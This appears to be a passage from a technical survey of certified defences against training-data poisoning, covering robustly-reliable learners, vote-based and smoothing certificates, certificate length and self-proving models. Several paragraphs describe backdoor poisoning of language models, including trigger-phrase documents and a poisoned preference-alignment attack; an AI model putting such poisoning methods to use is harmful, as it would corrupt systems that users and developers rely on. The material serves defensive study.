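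A developer can't compute the protected region because the target function is unknown, but can estimate it cautiously from the available data, even if they are already corrupt. An input is safe if all hypotheses with a training error of at most $3\eta$ agree on it. If the blood-marker data are clean, this estimate guarantees about 70% of inputs at a budget of 5%, compared with the 80% that are actually protected. Balcan and colleagues suggest using it in federated learning, where many machines hold the training data. If an attacker might control machines with a fraction $\eta$ of the data, the developer can use the estimate to decide whether to deploy the system or collect more data first.

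### Linear classifiers under attack

How much can the learner certify when inputs have more than one dimension? Balcan and colleagues work through linear classifiers on inputs spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. They show that the share of inputs an attacker can leave uncertified is at most

$$\pi\sqrt{d}\,(2\eta + \epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. If 1% of the data is poisoned, $\epsilon$ is 0.1% and $d$ is 9, this comes to just under 20%, so the learner certifies over 80% of inputs.

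The bound on the number of examples needed for a sampling error of 0.1% is on the order of ten million at these settings. It is proportional to $d/\epsilon^2$, plus a smaller term for the permitted chance of failure. More data cannot remove the $2\eta$. With 1% of the training data poisoned and the same $\epsilon$, the formula gives no guarantee once $d$ reaches about 230. The result is still far better than the exponential scaling that Hopkins and colleagues found for inputs in a ball. However, the bound here is for separators that pass through the centre, whereas Hopkins and colleagues allow separators anywhere.

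The procedure also needs an ERM program, and no such program is efficient in general for linear classifiers when some of the labels are wrong. For this case, Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm. It assumes a slightly weaker attacker, who can corrupt only a random subset of the examples, with each example included with probability $\eta$. It also requires the inputs to come from an isotropic log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction.

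The algorithm first uses an existing noise-tolerant method to find a separator whose error rate is at most a constant times $\eta$. For distributions of this kind, a low error rate means that the angle between this separator and the target is small, in proportion to $\eta$. If a new input is far enough from the separator and not too far from the centre, both separators therefore give it the same label, and the algorithm certifies that label. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm fails to certify only a fraction $\sqrt{d}\cdot\eta$ of inputs.

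This resembles the common practice of trusting predictions far from the boundary, which El-Yaniv and Wiener found needlessly cautious. Here distance from the boundary provides a proof, but only because of the shape of the distribution. The proof also holds only with probability $1-\delta$ over the training sample, whereas the ERM version has no such exception.

Balcan and colleagues also adapt the learner to cases where each label costs money, such as translations from a rare language. The learner goes through the unlabelled data in order and buys a label only if hypotheses with at most $\eta m$ mistakes so far disagree about it. It ends with the same protected region as before. An attacker who knows the procedure can corrupt the first $\eta m$ labels the learner will buy, so the saving is large only when $\eta$ is small.

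### Certificates that a prediction would not change

Most certified defences against poisoning give a stability certificate, which guarantees that an attacker with a limited budget could not have changed the prediction, but not that the prediction is correct. Balcan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that ignores its training data and labels everything negative. No amount of poisoning changes its predictions, so it has the strongest stability certificate on every input, including the positive ones it mislabels. It could not give correctness certificates unless "everything is negative" were the only hypothesis in the class.

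In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain stability by voting. They split the training data into $k$ parts, train a separate classifier on each part and output the label with the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so inserting or deleting one example doesn't move any of the others. It therefore affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

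Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up shrinks the lead by two, so the prediction is stable as long as the number of insertions and deletions is no more than about half the lead. For example, if 31 of 50 classifiers vote "cat" and 12 vote "dog", the lead is 19, and nine insertions or deletions cannot change the prediction. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

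The proof does not assume a hypothesis class, so it applies to neural networks, but each network is trained on little data. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi used 1,200 parts of about 50 images each. The individual networks were right 77% of the time, and their vote was right 96% of the time. For half of the test images, the vote was both correct and stable against 448 insertions or deletions. The photographs in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, are harder to classify from few examples. With 50 parts, the vote was right 70% of the time, and for half of the test images it was correct and stable against nine changes. With 250 parts, that number fell to five because the networks had become too inaccurate for the winning class to lead by many votes.

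These figures combine stability with accuracy on test images whose true labels the researchers knew. For a new image, the user sees only the size of the lead. A large lead means that the attacker did not change the label, so the label is as trustworthy as it would have been with clean data. That level of trustworthiness depends on the classifiers.

The voting proof makes the worst-case assumption that one bad example can flip a part's vote, so the certificate is conservative in simple problems. If we split the blood-marker data into 50 parts of 20 points, all 50 classifiers would almost certainly vote "positive" at 0.7, and the certificate would cover about 25 insertions or deletions. The robustly-reliable learner withstands any 99 replacements at the same point, because it uses the fact that the true classifier is a threshold.

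*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) nevertheless argues that voting may be close to the best possible defence in general. It conjectures that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, no defence can withstand more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a dataset of size $N$. If so, voting is optimal up to a constant factor, provided that the most data-efficient learner available is trained on each part of the data.

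Gao and colleagues use a similar vote to establish when learning under targeted attack is possible. If the corrupt examples become a vanishing share of the data as the dataset grows, the error rate can still approach zero, with stability certificates, for any class that is learnable without an attacker. If the attacker keeps a fixed share, this is no longer possible in general. Hanneke and colleagues show that the best achievable error rate in the realizable setting is, up to a constant factor, the VC dimension times the corrupt share $\eta$. With a VC dimension of 10 and 1% of the data corrupt, that is on the order of 10% for the worst-case distribution.

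In theory, a fixed number of bad examples should matter less as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues found that this didn't happen in ordinary language model training. The two results don't conflict, because the theory is about a specially designed learner and about the average over inputs from the original distribution, and a rare trigger phrase hardly affects that average. Clean text also contains almost nothing to counteract what a model learns about the trigger from the planted documents.

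Randomized smoothing also provides stability certificates, and researchers first used it against attacks on the new input itself. An attacker may, for example, change an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. The defender classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and takes a majority vote. A larger majority provably withstands a larger change to the image. Because the defender estimates the majority from a finite number of noisy copies, the certificate holds only with high probability.

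*Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) applies randomized smoothing to training data. The defender flips some training labels at random, trains a classifier on each noisy set of labels, and takes a vote among the classifiers. Training thousands of networks this way would take too much computation, so the method keeps the network's internal representation fixed and fits only a linear rule on top of it. A formula can then bound the vote without sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty rather than with high probability. On the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, an undefended network did worse than chance once an attacker had flipped 4% of the labels, while the smoothed classifier was guaranteed to keep 75% accuracy.

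Rosenfeld says this does not make a prediction right: "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways." He thinks stability is the better guarantee for decisions about loans or parole, where the main concern is that somebody may have rigged the outcome. That is reasonable if the worry is fraud, but a doctor who wants to know whether a patient is ill needs a correct prediction, and stability does not prove that a prediction is correct.

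A correctness certificate doesn't imply stability either. At 0.7, the learner certified "positive" against 199 corruptions, but 100 were enough for an attacker to make it abstain.

### Certified defences for larger models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and changing one token can change all the later ones. Requiring every token to stay the same is often too strict, since many wordings are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore add a second guarantee, called validity, that the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output. Forcing a specific output generally takes more corrupt examples than just changing which output wins, because the attacker's chosen output must get more votes than every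 alternative.

One test used a model that chooses which software tool to call. The 50,000 training examples were split into 500 parts, and one copy of the model was trained on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. That is about the most that a vote among 500 models can guarantee. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, and the certificate does not show which calls are wrong. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, although running them in parallel would avoid the delay.

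Voting can work much better in practice than its certificates guarantee. In another of their experiments, an attacker poisoned 10% of the data used to align a model with human preferences. An attack built around the company Tesla succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model, but only 5.7% against a vote of 20 models.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines voting with smoothing. Each model trains on a random selection of examples with added noise, and the certificate can cover changes to training images, training labels and the new image at once. Against an attacker who slightly alters 2% of the training images of the digits 1 and 7 and adds a trigger to the test image, over 45% of test predictions were both correct and certified. An earlier smoothing method that trains on all the data gave no useful certificates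 when more than 0.5% of the training images were altered. The experiments required training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) analyse the usual training procedure without changing it. They write the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst damage that any permitted attack could do. Earlier methods of this type give only an upper bound on the damage, and on the same small problems they could not guarantee an accuracy above 0%. The exact method is very slow. With a linear model and an artificial dataset of 100 points, it could prove the worst case within an hour only for attacks that flip fewer than six labels. The result also applies only to a fixed starting point and order of the training examples.

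None of these methods proves that an individual prediction is correct, a "more demanding task" according to *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025). Balcan and colleagues extend their own learner to the agnostic setting, but a large neural network can often fit its training data perfectly whichever label the new input gets. The learner then abstains because the training error is zero for both labels. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) tries to overcome this problem.

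## Can someone else check the certificate, and how long must it be?

The robustly-reliable learner gives a doctor a label and a number $\eta$. To rely on them, the doctor has to trust that the program computed both correctly from 1,000 records the doctor has never seen. Blum and colleagues want the program to also output a subset of the training examples, ideally a small one, that proves the label to anyone who accepts the hypothesis class and the corruption budget.

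They state the budget as a number of examples, $b$, instead of a fraction. A set of training examples certifies the label "positive" for a new input if at least one hypothesis makes at most $b$ mistakes on the set and every such hypothesis labels the input positive. Without the first condition, a set so contradictory that every hypothesis exceeded the budget would certify both labels.

As with the robustly-reliable learner, the label is correct if at most $b$ of the training examples are corrupt, because the target function then makes at most $b$ mistakes on the subset.

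Even a program that shows only the records that favour its answer cannot prove a false label, as long as the records are genuine and no more than $b$ of them are wrong. The doctor can also recheck the records in the certificate, and then doesn't need to assume anything about the quality of the rest of the data.

### Three classes and their certificates

In the blood-marker example, one record is enough to certify the patient at 0.7 if $b = 0$. The training patient at 0.501 is positive, and any threshold rule that labels 0.501 positive also labels every higher level positive. With a larger budget, the program needs $b+1$ positive examples at or below 0.7, because a rule that labels 0.7 negative gets all of them wrong and so exceeds the budget. The 200 positive points between 0.5 and 0.7 are therefore enough for any budget up to 199, in line with the learner's $\eta$ of 0.199.

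For any class, a certificate must contain at least $b+1$ examples, except on inputs where all hypotheses in the class agree. A hypothesis can get $b$ examples wrong and still be within the budget, so $b$ examples cannot rule out any hypothesis.

Now suppose the doctor has two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each expressed as a difference from a reference value. The hypotheses are linear separators through the origin, which label a patient ill if the weighted sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive and healthy if it is negative. One training patient, at $(1, 0)$, is ill, so $w_1$ must be positive. Another, at $(0, -1)$, is healthy, so $-w_2$ is negative and $w_2$ must be positive. A new patient at $(2, 3)$ has the sum $2w_1 + 3w_2$, which is positive for all positive weights. The two training records therefore prove that the new patient is ill, and the doctor can check the proof by hand.

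The same method works with $d$ measurements. The program multiplies each healthy patient's measurements by −1, which gives a point where every rule that fits the data has a positive sum. A new patient is provably ill exactly when their measurements are a sum of nonnegative multiples of the ill patients' measurements and the healthy patients' negated ones. Carathéodory's theorem states that if such a sum exists, one exists with at most $d$ terms. With ten measurements, ten records are therefore enough, even if the training data contain a million patients. The smallest certificate may be even shorter, but it can be hard to compute.

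If the separator does not have to pass through the origin, the limit rises to $d+1$. In the plane, for example, three ill patients prove that a fourth is ill if the fourth lies inside the triangle they form.

Even a simple class can require a long certificate, as the earlier example of 1,000 drug batches, exactly one of them contaminated, shows. A single record showing that another batch is contaminated proves that batch 700 is clean. But to prove that batch 1,000 is contaminated without testing it, the program has to show clean results for all 999 others, because any batch without a result could be the contaminated one.

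### The hollow star number

Certificate length doesn't depend on the VC dimension, the usual measure of a class's flexibility. Thresholds and the batch hypotheses both have a VC dimension of 1, but with $b = 0$ a certificate never needs more than one example for thresholds and can need 999 for the batch hypotheses.

The hollow star number determines the worst case. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) defined it in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* while studying learners that must output a hypothesis from the class. It is the size $k$ of the largest finite set of labelled examples such that no hypothesis fits the whole set, but whichever single label we change, some hypothesis then fits. For the batches, $k$ is 1,000. No hypothesis labels all 1,000 batches clean, but if we change any one label to "contaminated", the hypothesis for that batch fits.

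Suppose every example in a certificate for the label "positive" is necessary, and we add the new input with the wrong label, "negative". No hypothesis fits this larger set, because any hypothesis that fits the certificate labels the input positive. If we leave out one of the certificate's examples, some hypothesis fits all the rest, including the wrong label, since otherwise that example would have been unnecessary. This hypothesis must get the omitted example wrong, so it fits the whole set once we change that example's label. If we correct the new input's label instead, the target function fits the set. The larger set therefore has both properties and contains at most $k$ examples, so the certificate contains at most $k-1$.

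The argument also works in reverse. If we remove one example from the largest such set, the remaining $k-1$ examples certify the opposite of the removed example's label, and all of them are needed. So $k-1$ is exactly the worst-case length when $b = 0$.

The star number, which bounds how often an error-free learner abstains, is defined like the hollow star number except that some hypothesis must also fit the original labels. Straight lines in the plane have an infinite star number but a hollow star number of only 4. On the two facing arcs described earlier, an error-free learner must reject every new point. Whenever it can certify a point in the plane, though, three examples are enough.

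The hollow star number can fall without more predictions having certificates. Bousquet and colleagues show that adding the hypothesis that no batch is contaminated reduces the number to 2, so no certificate needs more than one example. But 999 clean results then no longer determine whether the last batch is contaminated, and the only way to certify that it is contaminated is to test it.

### Length when some examples may be corrupt

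With a budget of $b$, Blum and colleagues prove that certificates of at most

$$(b+1)(k-1)$$

examples are enough if the training inputs are independent draws from one distribution and the sample is large enough. The distribution must also give the new input some chance of landing in the agreement region of a clean sample.

Their proof splits a very large sample into chunks, each of which has some chance of certifying the input by itself. With enough chunks, at least $2b+1$ would very probably certify it if the data were clean. An adversary who corrupts $b$ examples can spoil at most $b$ of these chunks, so at least $b+1$ remain. Each remaining chunk contains a certificate of at most $k-1$ examples, and the program joins $b+1$ of these certificates together. A hypothesis with at most $b$ mistakes on the joined set makes no mistakes on at least one of the original certificates, so it gives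 the input the correct label.

A certificate built this way is also easy to check. At least one of its $b+1$ parts must be entirely correct, so the doctor can check the parts one at a time, as though no data were corrupt.

| Hypothesis class | VC dimension | Hollow star number $k$ | Longest certificate needed, $b=0$ | Length limit for sampled data, $b=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
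| Linear separators through the origin, 10 measurements | 10 | 11 | 10 | 60 |
| One contaminated batch in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 999 | 5,994 |

In the last row, inspectors would have to test each of the other 999 batches six times.

No smaller limit works for every distribution and new input. If the training data are an arbitrary set instead of a large random sample, certificates may have to be longer. For linear separators, the best upper limit Blum and colleagues can prove is $(d+b)^{O(b)}$, which grows much faster than $bd$. They leave open whether a budget of one corrupt example can force a certificate of about $d^2$ examples.

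### How much data it takes to certify an input

The hollow star number limits the length of a certificate but says nothing about how much data the program must collect before one exists. That depends on how close the new input is to the boundary. Blum and colleagues measure this with the certificate coefficient

$$\varepsilon_x = \inf_{h \,:\, h(x) \ne h^*(x)} \Pr_z\big[h(z) \ne h^*(z)\big],$$

where $h^*$ is the target function and $z$ is a random input. In words, it is the lowest error rate that a hypothesis can have while giving $x$ the wrong label.

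Suppose the true threshold for the blood marker is 0.4993 and levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A rule that labels 0.7 negative is wrong about everyone between 0.4993 and 0.7, so the coefficient at 0.7 is about 0.2. It is about 0.011 at 0.51 and 0.0002 at 0.4995. The learner's $\eta$ of 0.199 is in effect an estimate, from 1,000 examples, of the coefficient at 0.7. The user can't compute the exact coefficient without knowing the target function.

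With probability at least $1-\delta$, a clean random sample certifies $x$ with budget $b$ if its size is at least

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon_x}\left(b + d\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon_x} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant and $d$ is now the VC dimension. Everything is divided by $\varepsilon_x$ because an example counts against a wrong hypothesis only if it falls where that hypothesis and the target function disagree. For the hypotheses closest to the target, this happens about once in every $1/\varepsilon_x$ draws, or one draw in five for the patient at 0.7.

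The first term is $b$ because every hypothesis that mislabels $x$ must make more than $b$ mistakes. With a budget of 99 at 0.7, the program needs 100 positive examples between the true threshold and 0.7, which takes about 500 draws on average.

The term $\ln(1/\delta)$ allows for unlucky draws. With $b = 0$, one draw between 0.4993 and 0.7 is enough, and 14 draws have a more than 95% chance of including at least one. If the upper limit is 0.4995 instead of 0.7, the same chance takes about 15,000 draws.

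The middle term arises because the sample must rule out all the wrong hypotheses at once. It is hardly needed for thresholds, since an example that rules out the closest wrong threshold also rules out the more distant ones, but it is needed for the batches. Suppose batch 1,000 is the contaminated one and inspectors test batches at random from the other 999, with repeats possible. The coefficient is 1/999. The inspectors have to draw every one of the 999 before they can certify batch 1,000, which takes about 7,500 tests on average because the last few batches take a long time to turn up.

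For a finite class of $|H|$ hypotheses, the proof shows that a sample is large enough if it contains at least $2b/\varepsilon_x$ examples and at least $8\ln(|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon_x$. With 1,001 possible thresholds, $\varepsilon_x = 0.2$, $b = 99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, these come to 990 and about 400, so 990 clean examples are enough. If an attacker uses the budget, each wrong hypothesis may make up to 99 fewer mistakes on the altered data, so the first requirement doubles to 1,980.

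The sample can be enormous even when the certificate is short. Blum and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, all of them are positive, and the new input lies halfway between the centre and the surface. A flat cut through the new input can separate off an exponentially small share of the ball, so random examples rarely rule out the hypothesis that makes the cut. Suppose the program instead keeps only the examples in a ball of half the radius, centred on the new input. Any flat cut through the new input divides this smaller ball in half, so the coefficient rises to 1/2 and a number of examples proportional to $b+d$ is enough. But in ten dimensions, the program must draw about 1,000 examples on average for each one it keeps. It also needs a way to choose which examples to keep, and Blum and colleagues leave open how to do this in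 general when the distribution is unknown.

### Proofs that need no assumption about data

A certificate made of training examples is reliable only if the assumption about the hypothesis class is true. For some tasks, a program can prove its answer without any such assumption. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to answer a question and then prove the answer to a verifier, an efficient program that people write by hand for that task.

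Their test case is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the model supplies $-1$ and $3$ as the proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that $-1 \times 84 + 3 \times 30 = 6$. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. The proof is valid whether the model learned arithmetic properly, guessed, or trained on corrupt data.

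For harder problems, the verifier may send the model several rounds of queries, some chosen at random. Amit and colleagues require the verifier to be sound. This means that for every input and any prover, however powerful, it accepts a wrong answer with at most a small probability. That probability, which is zero for the greatest common divisor, comes from the random choices made during the exchange and doesn't depend on where the input came from.

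Soundness is a property of the verifier, but the rate at which the model finds proofs is still an average over some distribution of inputs. On 1,000 test pairs of numbers up to 10,000, the model that most often produced valid proofs did so 96.0% of the time and gave the correct answer 98.6% of the time. About 2.6% of its answers were correct but unproved, and the verifier rejects these along with the wrong ones. Unfamiliar inputs may lower the share that the model can prove, but they can't make the verifier accept a wrong answer. They also can't make Rivest and Sloan's reliable learner give a wrong answer, provided the target function is in the class.

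Some certificates in mathematics are much longer. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge produced it with Anthropic's model Claude and published no human-readable version because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

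People can accept the result without trusting Claude or reading the 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in any one of them. People still had to judge whether Mathlib's formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.

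A proof of this length is a certificate, but it explains little. Torres notes that the checks show that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. The certificates of Blum and colleagues are meant to both certify and explain a prediction, and a doctor may well learn something from ten comparable patients. With 5,994 test results, the doctor would also have to leave the checking to a computer.

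### Why a diagnosis is different

Proofs of this kind are possible when people can define a correct answer precisely enough to write a verifier for it. The theory that Amit and colleagues build on covers a very wide range of tasks, including every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. One example is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. A model may still be unable to find a proof that a verifier could check, and the prover may need far more computing power than the verifier.

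Nobody can write such a verifier for a diagnosis from an image. To check a proof that a blood cell is a monocyte, the verifier would need a definition of "monocyte" in terms of pixels. Developers train classifiers on labelled images because they don't have one. A second neural network could act as the verifier, but it would be another classifier with its own error rate.

As with the blood marker, the input may not determine the answer. If two patients have identical scans and only one is ill, no argument from the scan alone can prove which one it is. A biopsy might show which, but only by adding new evidence about the patient. From the image alone, a program can instead prove a fact about the classifier, for example that changing a few pixels would not alter its output.

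Diagnoses therefore depend on examples of earlier patients, and applying those examples to a new patient requires an assumption about how the cases are related. In a certificate made of training examples, that assumption is the hypothesis class. A proof checker could confirm that ten patient records and the class together imply that a new patient is ill, but it couldn't confirm that the class contains the true rule for the disease.

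## What is the certificate worth if the assumed class is wrong or too flexible?

Every certificate made from training examples depends on the target function being in the hypothesis class. If the class is too small, it may not contain the target function, and the learner can certify false labels. A larger class is more likely to contain it, but the learner may then be unable to certify anything.

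Suppose that blood-marker levels above 0.9 are harmless, so the roughly 100 training patients with such levels are all negative. No threshold rule describes this. For a new patient at 0.95, the robustly-reliable learner compares the best rule for each label. The rule with $t = 0.5$ labels the new patient positive and misclassifies the 100 training patients above 0.9. Any rule that labels the new patient negative misclassifies the 400 positive training patients between 0.5 and 0.9. The learner therefore outputs "positive" with $\eta$ of about 0.4, even though every training patient with a similar level is negative. This certificate is valid only if the true rule is a threshold.

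In this case, the user could at least see from the 100 errors that something is wrong. But suppose the exception is narrower, so that the marker is harmless only between 0.6004 and 0.6006, and no training patient has a level in that range. The rule with $t = 0.5$ then fits all 1,000 points, and the learner certifies "positive" at 0.6005 with $\eta$ of about 0.1. That label is wrong, even though nobody has corrupted any data.

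Enlarging the class makes it less likely to exclude the true rule, but it can also make the learner abstain more often. If the class contains every possible rule, the learner abstains on every input outside the training data, because for any such input, two rules fit the data perfectly and differ only on that input. Large neural networks are nearly this flexible.

### Matching the best rule in the class

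Even if the target function is not in the class, or the labels are noisy, some hypothesis in the class has the lowest error rate on new inputs. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) aim to match that hypothesis instead of the target function. They call a classifier pointwise-competitive if it gives the same label as the best hypothesis on every input it accepts.

The learner cannot tell which hypothesis is best, since the one with the fewest training errors may just have been lucky. It can, however, find a set of hypotheses that very probably contains the best one. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, use a standard bound on how far the training error of any hypothesis is likely to be from its true error rate. For $m$ independent examples and a class of VC dimension $d$, this distance is at most

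$$\sigma = 2\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2em/d) + \ln(8/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ sets the permitted chance of failure.

The best hypothesis in the class has a training error at most $\sigma$ above its true error. Its true error is no higher than that of the ERM hypothesis, which has the lowest training error in the class and a true error at most $\sigma$ above it. The training error of the best hypothesis is therefore at most $2\sigma$ above the lowest in the class. Wiener and El-Yaniv's low-error selective strategy (LESS) keeps every hypothesis within this margin and predicts only where they all agree. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the best hypothesis is among those it keeps.

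Agreement among a large majority of the hypotheses would not be enough. The best hypothesis may differ from all the others on a single input, which will probably be missing from the training data. Any vote would then give that input the opposite label to the best hypothesis's.

LESS needs the same two numbers as the robustly-reliable learner, the lowest training errors $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ for the two possible labels. It predicts the label with the lower error if the errors differ by more than $2\sigma$.

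This margin, $2\sigma$, is wide, at about 0.6 for thresholds with 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$. In the original blood-marker data, no threshold gets more than about half of the points wrong, so LESS keeps every threshold and abstains on every input. Elimination abstains on 0.3% of inputs with the same data.

*The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) narrows the margin when the ERM hypothesis makes few training errors. If it makes none, the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$. On the blood-marker data the margin is about 0.16, so the paper's learner abstains on about a third of inputs.

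If even the best hypothesis makes mistakes, more data may not reduce abstention to zero. Two rules that are each wrong 5% of the time can disagree on up to 10% of inputs, and it may take an enormous sample to tell which is better. If they are equally good, no sample is enough to prove they are equal, so the classifier has to match both and abstain where they disagree. Even in favourable cases, Gelbhart and El-Yaniv can therefore only guarantee an abstention rate roughly proportional to the best hypothesis's error rate.

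The earlier bounds for LESS fall to zero, but they rely on the assumption that any rule nearly as accurate as the best one gives nearly the same labels. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv object that this assumption is hard to justify in the noisy settings the method is meant for.

Running LESS exactly is also hard, because it relies on ERM, which is inefficient for linear classifiers when labels are noisy. Some versions of the problem are hard even to approximate. Wiener and El-Yaniv approximated LESS with support vector machines, which fit linear and curved boundaries. To force a label on a new input, they added the input with that label to the training data and gave it ten times the combined weight of all the other examples.

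The experiments used six collections of medical records, with 100 patients in each training set. With linear boundaries, the new method generally made fewer errors than the distance method, which rejects inputs near the boundary, at the same acceptance rate. The two did equally well on the hepatitis data. On the Pima diabetes data, the distance method's error rate never fell below 8%, however much it rejected, while the new method's fell steadily to zero.

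These results do not test the guarantee, because the experiments ranked inputs by the difference between the two errors and tried every possible cutoff instead of using $2\sigma$. With 100 examples, $2\sigma$ is greater than 1 for every class that has at least two hypotheses, so a learner that used it would have abstained on every patient.

### Why matching the best rule is not the same as being correct

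Suppose again that levels above 0.9 are harmless. The best threshold is still 0.4993, and it misclassifies 10% of patients. With about 210,000 examples, $2\sigma$ is 0.05, so LESS abstains only between about 0.45 and 0.55. It accepts every patient above 0.9 and gives all of them the wrong label. Its selective error is 11%, slightly worse than the 10% without abstaining, because it abstains only where the best rule is nearly always right. More data would narrow the abstention range around 0.5 but would not reduce the errors above 0.9.

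Balcan and colleagues extend their robustly-reliable learner in a similar way, with the same limitation. The user supplies an upper limit $\nu$ on the error of the best hypothesis on the uncorrupted training data. The learner keeps every hypothesis with a training error of at most $\eta + \nu$ and reports the largest $\eta$ at which they all agree on the input's label. If at most a fraction $\eta$ of the data is corrupt, this label matches that of every hypothesis with an error of at most $\nu$ on the clean data, so it can be wrong only if all of those hypotheses are wrong about that input. Unlike LESS, this version does not assume that the examples are random draws.

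The allowance for $\nu$ is subtracted from the certificate. In the original blood-marker data, setting $\nu$ to 0.05 reduces $\eta$ at 0.7 from 0.199 to 0.149. If levels above 0.9 are harmless, $\nu$ must be at least 0.1, and the learner still outputs "positive" at 0.95, with $\eta$ of about 0.3. This output is wrong because every low-error threshold is wrong at that level. If the user sets $\nu$ so low that no hypothesis qualifies, the guarantee is empty.

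The inputs protected against an attacker are those on which all hypotheses with a clean error of at most $2\eta + \nu$ agree. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with this guarantee can protect more inputs.

Matching the best rule in the class removes the errors that come from having too little data, which is useful to someone who would have been happy to use that rule. It does not remove errors that come from the class itself, which are the ones a doctor with a patient at 0.95 needs protection from.

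No learner can close this gap just by knowing that the class is nearly right. *Pointwise Confidence scores with provable guarantees* (Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and Lechner, 2021) studies scores that give a lower limit on the probability that a label is correct for one particular input. Suppose the learner knows only that some hypothesis in the class has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon > 0$. The paper proves that, with infinitely many possible inputs, no score can be informative for every distribution that meets this condition without sometimes overstating the probability. Knowing $\varepsilon$ limits how often the hypothesis is wrong but does not show on which inputs, so it could be wrong about the new patient.

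### Assuming that the true rule is simple

The class of all rules includes implausible ones that fit the blood-marker data, such as a rule that labels a patient at exactly 0.7 negative and everyone just above and below positive. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners* (Blum and Saless, 2026), the published version of *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, lets the user discount such rules by choosing a measure of complexity. The hypothesis class can then be as large as the user likes.

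The user also supplies a corruption budget $b$, the number of false examples an attacker may have added. For each input, the learner outputs a label $y$ and two complexity levels, $c_{\text{low}}$ and $c_{\text{high}}$. It works in two steps:

1. Find the simplest rule that makes at most $b$ mistakes on the training data. Its label for the new input is $y$, and its complexity is $c_{\text{low}}$.
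2. Find the simplest rule that makes at most $b$ mistakes and gives the input a different label. Its complexity is $c_{\text{high}}$.

If the attacker stayed within the budget, the target function makes at most $b$ mistakes on the data. Every rule that makes at most $b$ mistakes and disagrees with $y$ has a complexity of at least $c_{\text{high}}$. So if the target function's complexity is below $c_{\text{high}}$, $y$ is correct. If the two levels are equal, the learner abstains.

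One measure of complexity for rules on a line is the number of alternations, meaning how often the label changes from one end to the other. A threshold rule has one. In the original blood-marker data, a rule with one alternation fits every point. A rule that also labels 0.7 negative has three alternations, because it has to turn positive near 0.5, negative at 0.7 and positive again. The learner outputs "positive" with levels 1 and 3 for any budget up to 199. This label is also correct if very high marker levels are harmless, since the true rule then has only two alternations.

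At a marker level of 1.4, beyond all the training data, the learner outputs "positive" with certificate levels 1 and 2. A doctor who thinks that very high marker levels might be harmless can see that the certificate does not cover that possibility. At 0.6005, the learner again outputs "positive", with certificate levels 1 and 3. If the marker is harmless in a narrow range around 0.6005, the true rule has three alternations. The label is then wrong, but the certificate covers only rules with fewer than three alternations.

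Blum and Saless give an example with 16 training points, seven positive and nine negative. The new point lies in the middle of a run of four positives. No rule with fewer than seven alternations fits all 16 points.

| Budget $b$ | Label | $c_{\text{low}}$ | $c_{\text{high}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | positive | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | positive | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | positive | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | positive | 1 | 3 |
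| 5 | positive | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | abstains | 1 | 1 |
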